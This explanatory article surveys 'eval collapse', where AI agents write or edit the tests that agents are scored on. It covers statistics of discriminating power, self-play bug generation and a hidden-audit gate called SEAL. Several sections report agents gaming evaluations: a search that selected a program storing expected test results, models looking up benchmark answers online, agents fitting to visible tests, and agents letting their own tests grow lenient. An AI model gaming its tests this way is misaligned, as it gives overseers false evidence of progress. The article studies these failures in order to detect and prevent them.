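# Eval collapse in systems where AI agents write the tests that other agents optimise against

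## How AI agents come to be scored by tests that agents write

Eval collapse is a failure in which tests stop separating better AI agents from worse ones while the scores still look good. It can happen in systems where one agent writes the tests and another agent, or the same one, improves by scoring higher on them. The name has not settled, and researchers have mostly studied the problem under other headings, such as self-play and self-written tests. The systems in which it can happen are recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% dated from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

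In this literature, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a file or a program's output, chooses an action such as running a command or editing code, checks the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Chen and colleagues use the word harness for everything around the model that makes it an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them.

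### Evaluations and hill-climbing

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks together with a rule for scoring an agent's attempts at them. A benchmark is an evaluation that people share so that they can compare models. In SWE-bench, a widely used software benchmark, a model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report and must change the code to fix the bug. The project's own tests, which either pass or fail, determine the score. For work that has no such tests, the scorer is often another language model, which compares the attempt with a reference answer and grades it.

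Hill-climbing on an evaluation means repeatedly changing an agent and keeping the changes that raise its score. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a version for coding in which an agent edits its own code, runs a test suite, keeps whichever version passes more tests, and starts again.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) gives an unusually clear record of such a rise in score. Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a program that plays the Atari game Breakout using hand-written rules and no neural network. An early version scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball kept repeating the same path and hit no new bricks. Codex added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when the program hasn't scored for a while, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839. Many further changes had no effect, and then an adjustment for the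 last part of the game raised the score to 864, the maximum.

Codex changed only code there, which is one of two ways to change a solver. In this method, a person or an agent rewrites the solver's program, instructions or tools without changing its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. The other method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The reward is the number that the scorer assigns to an attempt. The score guides the changes in both methods, but a person can read code edits and undo them one at a time, which nobody can do with a change to billions of weights.

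### One round of the loop

In the Breakout case, the points came from an existing game, whereas in the loops where eval collapse can occur, an agent writes the tasks too.

Suppose a developer wants a better bug-fixing agent and has plenty of working code but no collection of bugs to practise on. One agent, the generator, makes forty broken copies of the code, each with a bug in a different place. For example, it might change a date function so that adding a month to 31 January gives an impossible date. For each bug, it writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the broken code. The bug-fixing agent, the solver, then receives each broken codebase with a short fault report and submits a repair. A scorer runs the tests and counts the repairs that pass, say 22 out of 40.

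An agent, possibly the solver itself, then rewrites the solver's instructions so that the solver always reproduces a fault before it edits anything. The new version attempts the same forty tasks and repairs 27. It replaces the old version, and the generator starts the next round by writing forty new bugs, perhaps harder ones. In reinforcement learning, the forty results instead serve as rewards for adjusting the solver's weights, but the roles stay the same.

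The test score is the only evidence in the loop of which version is better. If a test checks the exact wording of an error message that the fault report never mentioned, an agent can lose a point for a sound repair or gain one by guessing the wording. A score of 27 in one round also can't be compared with a score of 27 in the next, because the tasks have changed. The score counts repairs to bugs that another agent invented, which may or may not track skill at repairing the bugs that people report.

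### Who writes the tests, and for whom

Developers have arranged these roles in three main ways. In the simplest, one agent writes the tests for its own changes. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind to study it in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, again with programs that play Atari games. Each run starts from a weak program and a small set of tests and lasts ten rounds. In every round a language model reads the current code, the feedback so far and the test results. It then rewrites the file that holds the program, π, and the file that holds the tests, T, to propose a new pair (π′, T′). The model reports the score V<sub>T′</sub>(π′), which is the new program's mark on the new tests. This score can rise because the program is better or because the tests are easier, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

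Everyday coding agents can follow the same pattern, even if no one calls it self-improvement. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that writes both a program and a test suite from its own reading of a specification, then revises the program until it passes those tests and any others the agent can see. When the agent's job ends once the tests pass, the tests act as a reward, although no weights change.

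In other systems, a generator and a solver train together, often as two roles of one model. This technique, called self-play, comes from board games, where AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. A well-known early example for language models is Absolute Zero, in which one model proposes coding tasks and learns by solving them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to real codebases, using a system similar to the bug-fixing example above.

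The model starts with a codebase and the software it depends on, but no information about how to run the tests. In its first role, it explores the code, works out how to run the tests, and plants a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would have caught the bug, to imitate one that the project's tests missed. Automatic checks then decide whether the task is valid. For example, some tests that passed before must now fail, and restoring each file the bug touches, on its own, must make at least one failing test pass, which ensures that every changed file contributes to the bug. A validity gate is a filter that admits a generated task only if it passes such checks. In its second role, the same model receives the broken code and the deleted tests, which show what the code should do, and tries to repair it. Failed repairs are reused as new bugs, on the reasoning that they resemble the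 mistakes developers make.

Both roles earn rewards, and both sets of rewards adjust the one set of weights. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks;
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or none does;
- 1 − 1.8s in between.

The generator therefore receives a reward of 0.55 for a bug that the solver repairs in a quarter of its attempts, and −0.35 for one that it repairs in three quarters. The reward is highest for bugs that are hard but not impossible for the current solver.

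Wei and colleagues tested the trained model on benchmarks from outside the training loop. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers had checked, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same codebases with human-written bug reports and tests. The result covers only one base model, of 32 billion parameters, but it is evidence that agent-written tests can teach a model skills that carry over to human-written ones. *SWE-growth* (2026) varies the design by using a bug injector, a student that learns to repair the bugs, and a fixed-weight teacher that attempts the same bugs under matching limits.

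A separate agent can also build a benchmark for many solvers without training any of them. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent at Meta, called a meta-agent, which searches the company's past code changes for suitable tasks. A solver gets the title and summary of a change and the code from before it. A language model then grades the solver's version against the one that the company's engineers merged.

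The meta-agent then runs several Claude models, which humans have ranked in advance, on the candidate benchmark. It accepts the benchmark only if the stronger models beat the weaker ones by at least 5 percentage points and every pass rate lies between 10% and 85%. Otherwise, it repairs the benchmark and tries again. In one case, two models that should have differed passed 70% and 68% of the tasks. The meta-agent rewrote its search to favour larger code changes, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the two models then passed 67% and 59%.

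In that system, the benchmark improves while the solvers stay the same, and a person reviews every acceptance. The full loop forms only when a team then tunes an agent against the finished benchmark. *AutoSciBench* (2026) extends automatic benchmark construction to agents that do scientific work, and adapts its tasks as the agents improve.

### Why developers hand test-writing to agents

Fixed benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as the models improve. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark as saturated when models come close to full marks, and by that standard SWE-bench went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. In a self-improvement loop, a fixed evaluation becomes a problem before it is saturated. Iacob and colleagues found that their search stalled when they held the evaluation fixed, because every candidate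 in a strong population looked about equally good. They responded with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators change along with the agents. People are still writing new benchmarks quickly, and *TestJack* (2026) reports 210 new ones for code in 2024 and 316 in 2025.

A carefully checked benchmark takes a great deal of labour to make. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject a valid solution, and discarded 68.3% in all. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the final set still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. A software team that wants a benchmark for its own code can't repeat that work, and Shahidi and colleagues remark that teams often skip the checking. A round of their automatic procedure takes some 480 agent runs and can finish within a few hours. Running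 an evaluation can also be expensive, and in *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether agents can build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks that still rank models in the same way.

Reinforcement learning also needs large numbers of good tasks, and *Socratic-SWE* (2026) names their scarcity in software engineering as the bottleneck. Even a large stock of old tasks may not be enough. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their model only on repairing bugs left over from earlier runs, and it did worse than the version that kept inventing new ones. They attribute the difference to the new bugs changing along with the solver.

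A loop selects its next version using a verdict on each attempt. Zhang and colleagues point out that a task without a checker therefore can't enter the loop until someone writes one, and that most tasks taken from real use have none. For some tasks a script can't do the checking, since no script can tell whether prose is well written. Guo and colleagues note that when an agent revises its own program round after round, a human can't rewrite the full specification after every edit, so the agent has to keep the tests up to date.

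These reasons concern supply and cost, and don't show that agents write good tests. The quality varies widely. Zhang and colleagues had seven ordinary coding harnesses, all running the same model, write checkers for a set of customer-service tasks. The checkers' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A missing verdict counted as an error.

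The pressure to automate grows as agents do more development work. The most detailed public figures on that work come from Anthropic's reports about itself. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, but warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic uses, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude works without a human supervisor. Neither figure measures test-writing separately, but Anthropic also publishes the share of Claude's coding sessions that succeed, as judged by another Claude.

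## What eval collapse means and how it differs from other test failures

The success rates Anthropic publishes for Claude's coding sessions are only as reliable as the Claude model that judges them. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every self-improving agent loop assumes a reliable metric already exists. Eval collapse is one specific way that assumption can fail, so the term doesn't cover every bad test.

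### The definition

An evaluation has collapsed when the improvement loop changes the tests and scores on them stay high or rise but no longer rank agents by target performance. Changing the tests includes writing new ones, editing old ones and choosing which to keep. Target performance is how well an agent does the work the tests are meant to represent, measured outside the loop. For a bug-fixing agent, it might be the share of real users' bug reports it resolves correctly.

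The definition requires high or rising scores because falling scores would prompt someone to investigate. In a collapsed evaluation, the scores look like progress, so the loop continues and keeps both good and bad changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends tracking performance on held-out tasks, which the improvement process doesn't use, to separate real gains from artifacts of that process.

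The nearest published use of the term is in TianPan.co's blog post *The Eval That Converges, Then Quietly Collapses*, which is about graders. A team keeps refining its scoring guide, adds examples to its model judge's instructions, and trains new human raters on the old raters' decisions. The graders come to agree because they have learned the same conventions, and the score settles at a value that the team mistakes for the limit of the model's ability. In the post, people make these changes, but the check it proposes would also suit a loop run by agents. The team keeps an archive of outputs known to be bad, mixes them into each round, and checks whether they still score poorly.

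Researchers have mostly measured a related quantity, the gap between the score inside a loop and performance outside it. Guo and colleagues measure a verifier-deployment gap, which compares a program's score on agent-written tests with its results in a hidden evaluation. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses an intrinsic-grounded gap, which is how much a solver's answers agree with one another minus how often they are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compares the pass rate a model gives its own maths answers with their verified accuracy. Over five rounds of self-play, the pass rate rose to about 0.9 while accuracy stayed flat.

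A gap doesn't by itself mean the ranking has failed. Suppose the tests are somewhat easier than the target work, and agents with true success rates of 50% and 70% score 80% and 90%. The self-scores are too high by 30 and 20 points, but the better agent still usually comes out ahead, and hill-climbing still works. The size of a gap also depends on how accurate the model is, because a model that is right 84% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 16 points. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the gap was 0.735 in a setting where the model began with 21% of its answers right, and 0.086 in one where it began with 84% right.

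### Discriminating power, with a worked example

The definition depends on discriminating power, which is how reliably a test set gives the better of two agents the higher score. Suppose two agents succeed on 50% and 70% of the target work, and both take 100 tests. If their pass rates on those tests are p and q, the expected difference in score is q − p. Assuming the results are independent, the standard error of that difference, or the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100).

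| 100 tests of this kind | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Expected difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative of the target work | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 6.8 points |
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 1.7 points |
| Yes/no questions with random answer keys | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 7.1 points |

On the representative tests, the better agent scores higher more than 99% of the time. On the easy tests, it scores higher about 61% of the time, ties about 21% and loses about 18%. A loop that relied on the easy tests would often keep the worse agent, and both agents' scores would look excellent.

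The scores of 98% and 99% on the easy tests follow from the Rasch model, a standard model of test results. In this model, the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability θ minus the test's difficulty z: p = σ(θ − z), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Agents that pass 50% and 70% of the same tests differ in ability by about 0.85. If the tests become easier until the weaker agent passes 98% of them, the stronger agent should pass 99.1%. The gap in scores shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 1, although the difference in ability hasn't changed. The model also describes coding agents reasonably well. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports fitting it to 67,000 results from 134 systems. On results left out of the fit, the model scored 0.94 at telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

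Easy tests still carry a little information, so a developer could in principle compensate by using more of them. It would take about 2,600 of the easy tests to separate these two agents as well as 100 representative ones do. But adding more tests with random answer keys doesn't help, because skill has no effect on their scores. If half of the representative set had random keys, the expected difference would halve to 10 points, while the standard error would barely change, at 6.9.

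Discriminating power also depends on which agents are being compared, and successive versions in a hill-climbing loop are often close in ability. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the old version repaired 22 of 40 bugs and the new one repaired 27. The difference is 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 11, so chance could easily explain it even if every test were sound. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which draws on 123 rounds of a robot-skill loop, concludes that developers should set acceptance thresholds that respect the sample size, reproduce every difference, test situations that exercise the changed skill, and keep a locked set of tests that the loop has never used for selection.

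### Four forms of collapse

Tests in a loop can lose their discriminating power by becoming too easy, faulty, self-confirming or too narrow. All four problems can arise in the bug-fixing loop.

The tests are too easy if the generator drifts towards bugs that every version of the solver can already repair. Each version then scores close to 100%, as in the second row of the table.

A faulty test has a defect, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, that stops its score from reflecting skill. Faulty tests contribute to eval collapse when the average score stays high despite them. This happens when a test accepts almost any repair, when the faulty tests are mixed with easy ones, or when the solver learns to predict the generator's mistakes. A set made up entirely of tests with random keys wouldn't count as eval collapse, because scores would be at chance level and look poor.

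Self-confirming tests share the solver's errors. Suppose the test generator and the solver both treat every fourth year as a leap year. The generator writes a test that expects 29 February 2100 to exist, the solver's code accepts the date, and the test passes. An agent that had learned the correct rule, under which 2100 is not a leap year, would fail. Self-confirming tests can therefore rank a worse agent above a better one, as well as make the two harder to tell apart.

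Tests that are too narrow cover only part of the target work, though they may be correct and suitably difficult. If all forty bugs concern dates, the loop will keep any change that helps with dates, even if it makes the solver worse at everything else.

The survey by Chen and colleagues divides the failures of self-improvement in a partly similar way. It describes a self-confirming loop, in which a generator and an evaluator with the same weights make correlated errors, and it lists loss of diversity as a separate failure. They argue that the loop does not generally need an adversary, and they treat reward hacking as the special case in which an agent games an explicit judge. The leap-year example fits the general case, since both agents apply the rule they believe to be correct.

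### Saturated, flawed and contaminated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark produces near-perfect scores, as do tests that are too easy, but it does so because the agents improved while the tests stayed the same. Its high scores are still good evidence that the agents can do those particular tasks, and anyone can compare this year's score with last year's. If the tests got easier along the way, a score of 98% isn't good evidence that the agents can do the original tasks, and comparing it with earlier scores doesn't show whether they improved.

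Saturation still limits a loop, as the stalled search of Iacob and colleagues showed. In the University of Cambridge's article about that work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Iacob describes the test as "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". When a loop stalls, its developers can at least see that something is wrong and respond with harder tests.

Flawed tests also existed before agents wrote tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that its screening found many bug descriptions that lacked information a solver needed, besides the tests that could reject valid repairs. A test set can also be too narrow from the start. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use without changes, because of poor test coverage,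 formatting or general quality. Automatic tests that check only function would miss these problems. Neither case is eval collapse, because no loop changed the tests. The flaws may bias every comparison on such a benchmark, but they don't get worse from round to round.

Contamination means that the solver has already seen the questions or answers, either in its training data or through a search during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The tests were still sound and could rank agents that hadn't seen the answers. A loop that keeps writing new tasks is less exposed to leaked answers, but its results depend on the quality of those tasks.

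### Reward hacking against a fixed test

Reward hacking is harder to tell apart from eval collapse. It occurs when an agent raises its score on an imperfect measure without a matching improvement in what the measure is meant to track. Even a test that never changes can lose its ability to separate stronger agents from weaker ones, because the agents adapt to its weaknesses.

Two papers by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happens: *SpecBench* (2026) and an earlier ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. In the workshop study, three frontier models rewrote code for up to 100 steps, keeping versions that did well on a public score. Forty-three tasks came from KernelBench, where the aim is to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the small program alone, and the private score was the speed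 of training a whole AI model that used the program. Ten more tasks, on problems such as scheduling and packing, came from ALE-Bench. For these, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full set.

The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public success and the share with a real success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100.

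"Reward hacking" is a strong label for some of these cases. The count includes any kernel that ran faster alone but made no difference to a full training run, or failed to work in one, so it mixes deliberate exploits with honest work that didn't carry over. In both cases the public score was misleading, and it grew more misleading the longer the search ran. When the models were asked to review their own progress for signs of hacking after each new best score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

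*SpecBench* shows the loss of discriminating power more directly. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 large programs, such as a database and a C compiler, and let them see tests that each checked a single feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. Both stronger and weaker models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests, because its features worked alone but not together.

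Selection can also replace a better program with a worse one. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later selected a program that stored the expected results. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

A gap can appear without any exploit. Zhao and colleagues also examined a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the whole suite but scored only 83.3% on the hidden tests. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in development had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

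*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap when coding agents built other agents. In one part of the benchmark, a coding agent received two example cases and a written requirement for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It could submit versions and see their scores on the examples. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Five coding agents each attempted ten such tasks. Eleven of the 50 resulting agents had final scores of at least 90 on the examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

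The average over all 50 was 11.2, so a score above 90 on the examples did not identify a better agent. The hidden cases were also limited in how well they could distinguish between agents. Twenty of the 50 agents scored zero on them, and 58% of the hidden runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Much of the gap therefore reflects fragile code, and only part reflects fitting to the examples.

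Another part of *AgentSWE* removes some of that doubt. The coding agents improved an existing agent on an established benchmark, and the researchers drew the visible and hidden tasks from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Harder hidden tasks can't explain this gap, though selection can explain some of it. The procedure kept the version with the highest visible score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Wang and colleagues also found that builders had fitted their agents to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 runs.

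Imperfect visible tests can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two of the tasks that started from nothing, two examples raised the average hidden score by 34.3 and 29.3 points compared with none. Four gave no further improvement. Reward hacking also doesn't always increase as agents improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a line of self-improved agents with Zhao and colleagues' KernelBench design and found that later agents hacked less, although the grade used to select them never measured hacking. The experiment doesn't show which changes were responsible.

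All these studies used fixed tests, so scores at step 10 and step 100 were on the same scale, and the researchers could prepare a single set of hidden tests for the whole run. If the loop writes the tests, the scale can change as the agent does. Guo and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their own subject from reward hacking. An agent that controls its tests can raise its score without intending to cheat, by choosing easier cases, lowering the pass mark or concentrating on a few local situations.

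A failure on AI-written tests isn't necessarily eval collapse. A language model drafted the *AgentSWE* cases, and the researchers checked and revised them. The cases then stayed the same while the coding agents worked, so the results are evidence about overfitting to fixed tests.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a problem of training data. According to the summary of research in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can end up with a degraded distribution of outputs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a loss of information from one generation to the next and treats it as independent of unreliable self-evaluation.

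Eval collapse and model collapse can each happen without the other. In the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues, the agents rewrote programs and no model was trained, so model collapse was impossible, yet the tests still failed. In the opposite case, a model gets worse while its evaluation keeps working. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a model trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning improved on its own target measure and then collapsed on it. Anyone watching that measure could see the fall and stop the training.

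The two failures could reinforce each other when one model writes both the questions and the answers. If training narrows what the model produces, its tests are likely to narrow too, losing the kinds of question that would have exposed the change.

### Borderline cases

Developers sometimes make a curriculum easier on purpose. Under the Rasch model, the two agents from the worked example might pass only 1% and 2.3% of very hard tests. The expected difference is 1.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8, so the tests barely distinguish the agents. If the generator eases the tests until the agents pass 50% and 70%, scores jump although neither agent has improved. This isn't eval collapse, because the easier tests rank the agents far better than the hard ones did. The developers would be wrong only if they mistook the jump for progress. Collapse would begin if the generator kept easing the tests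 until the agents passed 98% and 99%.

An agent may also really improve while its test scores stay the same. In one unprotected run by Guo and colleagues, an agent's Breakout program reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%. The evaluation had collapsed even as the program's score more than doubled from 7.5 to 18.1, because the tests rated the good and bad versions alike. Collapse is a property of the tests, so an agent can still improve by luck under a collapsed evaluation, but such a gain has little protection, as the later fall to 12.2 shows.

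At the other extreme, the tests may be so hard that every agent scores zero. Such tests can't separate better agents from worse ones, as with the 20 agents in *AgentSWE* that all scored zero on the hidden cases, but this isn't eval collapse as defined here because the scores are neither high nor rising. The self-play system of Wei and colleagues discourages such tests by penalising bugs that no attempt repairs. A developer would soon notice that every score was zero, but a loop that rewarded the generator only for defeating the solver would keep producing these tests.

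## Why tests become too easy when an agent writes them for its own changes

An agent that writes tests for its own work has an incentive to make them easy, because every test it fails is an obstacle to its next version. A generator rewarded for defeating a solver has the opposite incentive.

In the loop that Guo and colleagues built, the new program can score higher on the new tests because the program is better, the cases are easier, the pass mark is lower, or the tests share a mistake with the program.

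### How a rising score can hide a worse program

Suppose a Breakout program returns the ball in 12 of 20 test launches. The agent rewrites both files, and the new program returns the ball in 18 of 20 new launches, so the self-score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Now suppose someone runs the new program on the old launches and it succeeds in only 10. If V<sub>T</sub>(π) is the score of program π on tests T, the rise splits like this:

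V<sub>T′</sub>(π′) − V<sub>T</sub>(π) = [V<sub>T</sub>(π′) − V<sub>T</sub>(π)] + [V<sub>T′</sub>(π′) − V<sub>T</sub>(π′)]

0.9 − 0.6 = (0.5 − 0.6) + (0.9 − 0.5)

The program's score on the old tests fell by 0.1. Switching to new tests added 0.4, and the agent reports only the net gain of 0.3.

Running new programs on the old tests would reveal easier test cases and lowered pass marks, but not a mistake that the old tests shared with the program. A lower score on the old tests is not always a bad sign, since some of those tests may have been wrong and the agent may have been right to replace them.

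An agent's tests can become too easy even when it isn't trying to cheat. A failing test draws the agent's attention, and the agent can make it pass by changing either the program or the test. A test that is too lenient already passes, so the agent has no reason to look at it again. Over many rounds, the agent will tend to correct the tests that are too strict and leave the ones that are too lenient. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the wider danger as an evaluation loop that gradually fits its own evidence, and extends the concern to agents that write their own acceptance tests.

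Tests can also weaken when nobody edits them. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents keep a project's tests up to date, has a category for tests that still pass after a code change but don't meaningfully check the new behaviour.

*VerifierBench* (2026) gives examples of the shared mistake outside self-improvement. Agents wrote checkers for given tasks and then tested their own checkers. Sixteen of the checkers imposed a condition that the task didn't justify, and for eight of these the agent had tried only solutions that met the condition. One checker, for a bug in the web framework Django, limited where a repair could go. The agent fixed several technical faults until its tests behaved as intended, but it never tried a repair outside those limits. Another checker mishandled solutions that left out an optional argument, and every valid solution the agent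 tried included it.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and neither would tests with bad solutions. A bad solution can break both a real requirement and the unjustified condition, so the checker rejects it and appears to be working. These checkers were too strict, but the same gap in testing can also hide a checker that is too lenient.

### The Atari experiments

Guo and colleagues ran their loop with seven language models on five Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. To measure the verifier-deployment gap, they recorded two numbers in each round. The first, the self-score, is usually the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes. The second, which they call deployment truth, is the program's score in games the agent never sees. For the final program, they averaged this score over 30 complete games.

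The hidden games also behave differently from the ordinary ones. One of the changes is sticky actions, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) defines as a fixed probability at each step that the game repeats the program's previous action instead of the one it just chose. In Breakout, for example, the paddle may slide past the ball when the program chose to stop under it.

All 35 combinations of model and game finished with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final program scored below the reference for random play. Six of those 15 lost every point at Pong, which gives the lowest possible score, −21. That is only slightly worse than chance, since a random player loses nearly every point too, but a program that loses every point is useless and these six still scored at least 0.70 on their tests.

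The altered dynamics make the size of the gap hard to interpret. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research on game-playing agents, reports that sticky actions usually lower scores, even for trained agents. An agent that wrote fair and thorough tests of the ordinary game would therefore still tend to overrate its program. Also scoring the same programs in the unaltered games would show how much of the gap comes from the altered dynamics.

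The two numbers are also on different scales. On Breakout, Guo and colleagues divide each model's result by the best average result of any model, so the best model gets full marks however badly it plays.

Changes within a run are easier to interpret, because every version of a program faces the same altered games. Guo and colleagues use these changes to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful program, but its tests still give near-perfect scores. In a failure to retain, such as the Breakout run that fell from 17.6 to 7.5, the agent finds useful behaviour and later edits it away, while the tests change to fit the new program's mistaken assumptions.

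Both kinds of failure appear in a smaller comparison of four models on Breakout. Without protection, the programs' scores peaked at 14.6 on average and finished at 7.7, so later edits erased nearly half of the peak score. MiniMax-M2.7 never scored above 3.6, which is mainly a failure to discover.

All of these scores are low compared with the 864 that Codex reached on Breakout in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. Codex had feedback from the game itself, including real scores and videos of its failures. The two set-ups also differ in model, dynamics and number of attempts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

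Stronger models were more stable in the Atari runs, while weaker ones tended to damage strategies they had already found. But the stronger models still misjudged how their programs would do in the hidden games. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a related weakness in competition mathematics. On 86 problems, models from two frontier families produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts far more often than they could identify it, and the gap widened as the models became more capable. Mathematics problems are very different from Atari programs, but neither result suggests that models will stop misjudging their own work as they improve.

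### Rules for the agent's own tests

An obvious response is to restrict how the agent may change its tests. Guo and colleagues tried two restrictions on Breakout. The monotone rule let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them. The discriminative rule required the new program to beat a trivial baseline.

Under each rule, four of the six models had lower final game scores than with no rule. Self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00 throughout. The lower game scores are weak evidence that the rules do harm, since four or more of the six models would score lower by chance about a third of the time. They are better evidence that the rules don't reliably help.

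The monotone rule only catches visible weakening. An agent could keep every old test and add 50 launches that all send the ball straight at the paddle, which would make the test suite longer but no better at finding faults. The rule could also lock in an early error, because removing a wrong test looks like weakening the suite.

The discriminative rule's standard is too low. If the baseline is a paddle that never moves, the current program, which scores 18, beats it, but so does the new program about to replace it, which scores 8. To choose between the two programs, the loop needs a test that compares them, and neither rule requires one.

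Machine-written tests can work well when they check new code against the current version's behaviour. *Small but Mighty* (2026) studied agents that rewrite the code that runs them, and it generated test suites that record how the existing code behaves. The projects' own tests rejected only 25.3% of the rewrites that changed behaviour, and the generated suites more than doubled that rate. However, these suites detect changes in behaviour, including bug fixes, so a loop that is looking for improvements also needs a way to tell which changes are good.

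### SEAL, a hidden audit

Guo and colleagues propose a gate that makes the missing comparison. They call it SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, and it works as follows:

1. The agent writes a new program and new tests, as before.
2. Software outside the agent's control runs the new program and the current one through a fixed audit, which the agent can neither write nor read.
3. The software compares the two audit scores and allows for a small drop, called the slack. If A is the audit score and ε the slack, it accepts the new version when A(π′) ≥ A(π) − ε.
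4. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its proposal, which is one bit of information.
5. After a rejection, the software keeps the whole current state, including the old tests, and the agent starts its next attempt from there.

Keeping the old tests as well as the old program matters because tests that the agent rewrote to suit a rejected program could otherwise carry that program's assumptions into the next round.

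The gate allows some slack because game scores vary by chance, and without it the gate would reject many programs that are just as good as the current one. But the slack also lets through a series of small declines. With a slack of 1 point, a program could fall from 15 to 14.2 and then to 13.4, since each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, writes of SEAL that passing a gate with a tolerance doesn't prove that performance in deployment keeps improving.

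On Breakout, SEAL gave higher final scores than the unprotected loop for all six models, and also beat both rules on self-written tests. Gemini-3-Flash scored 7.9 with the unprotected loop and 30.0 with SEAL. If SEAL made no difference, six wins out of six would happen by chance one time in 64.

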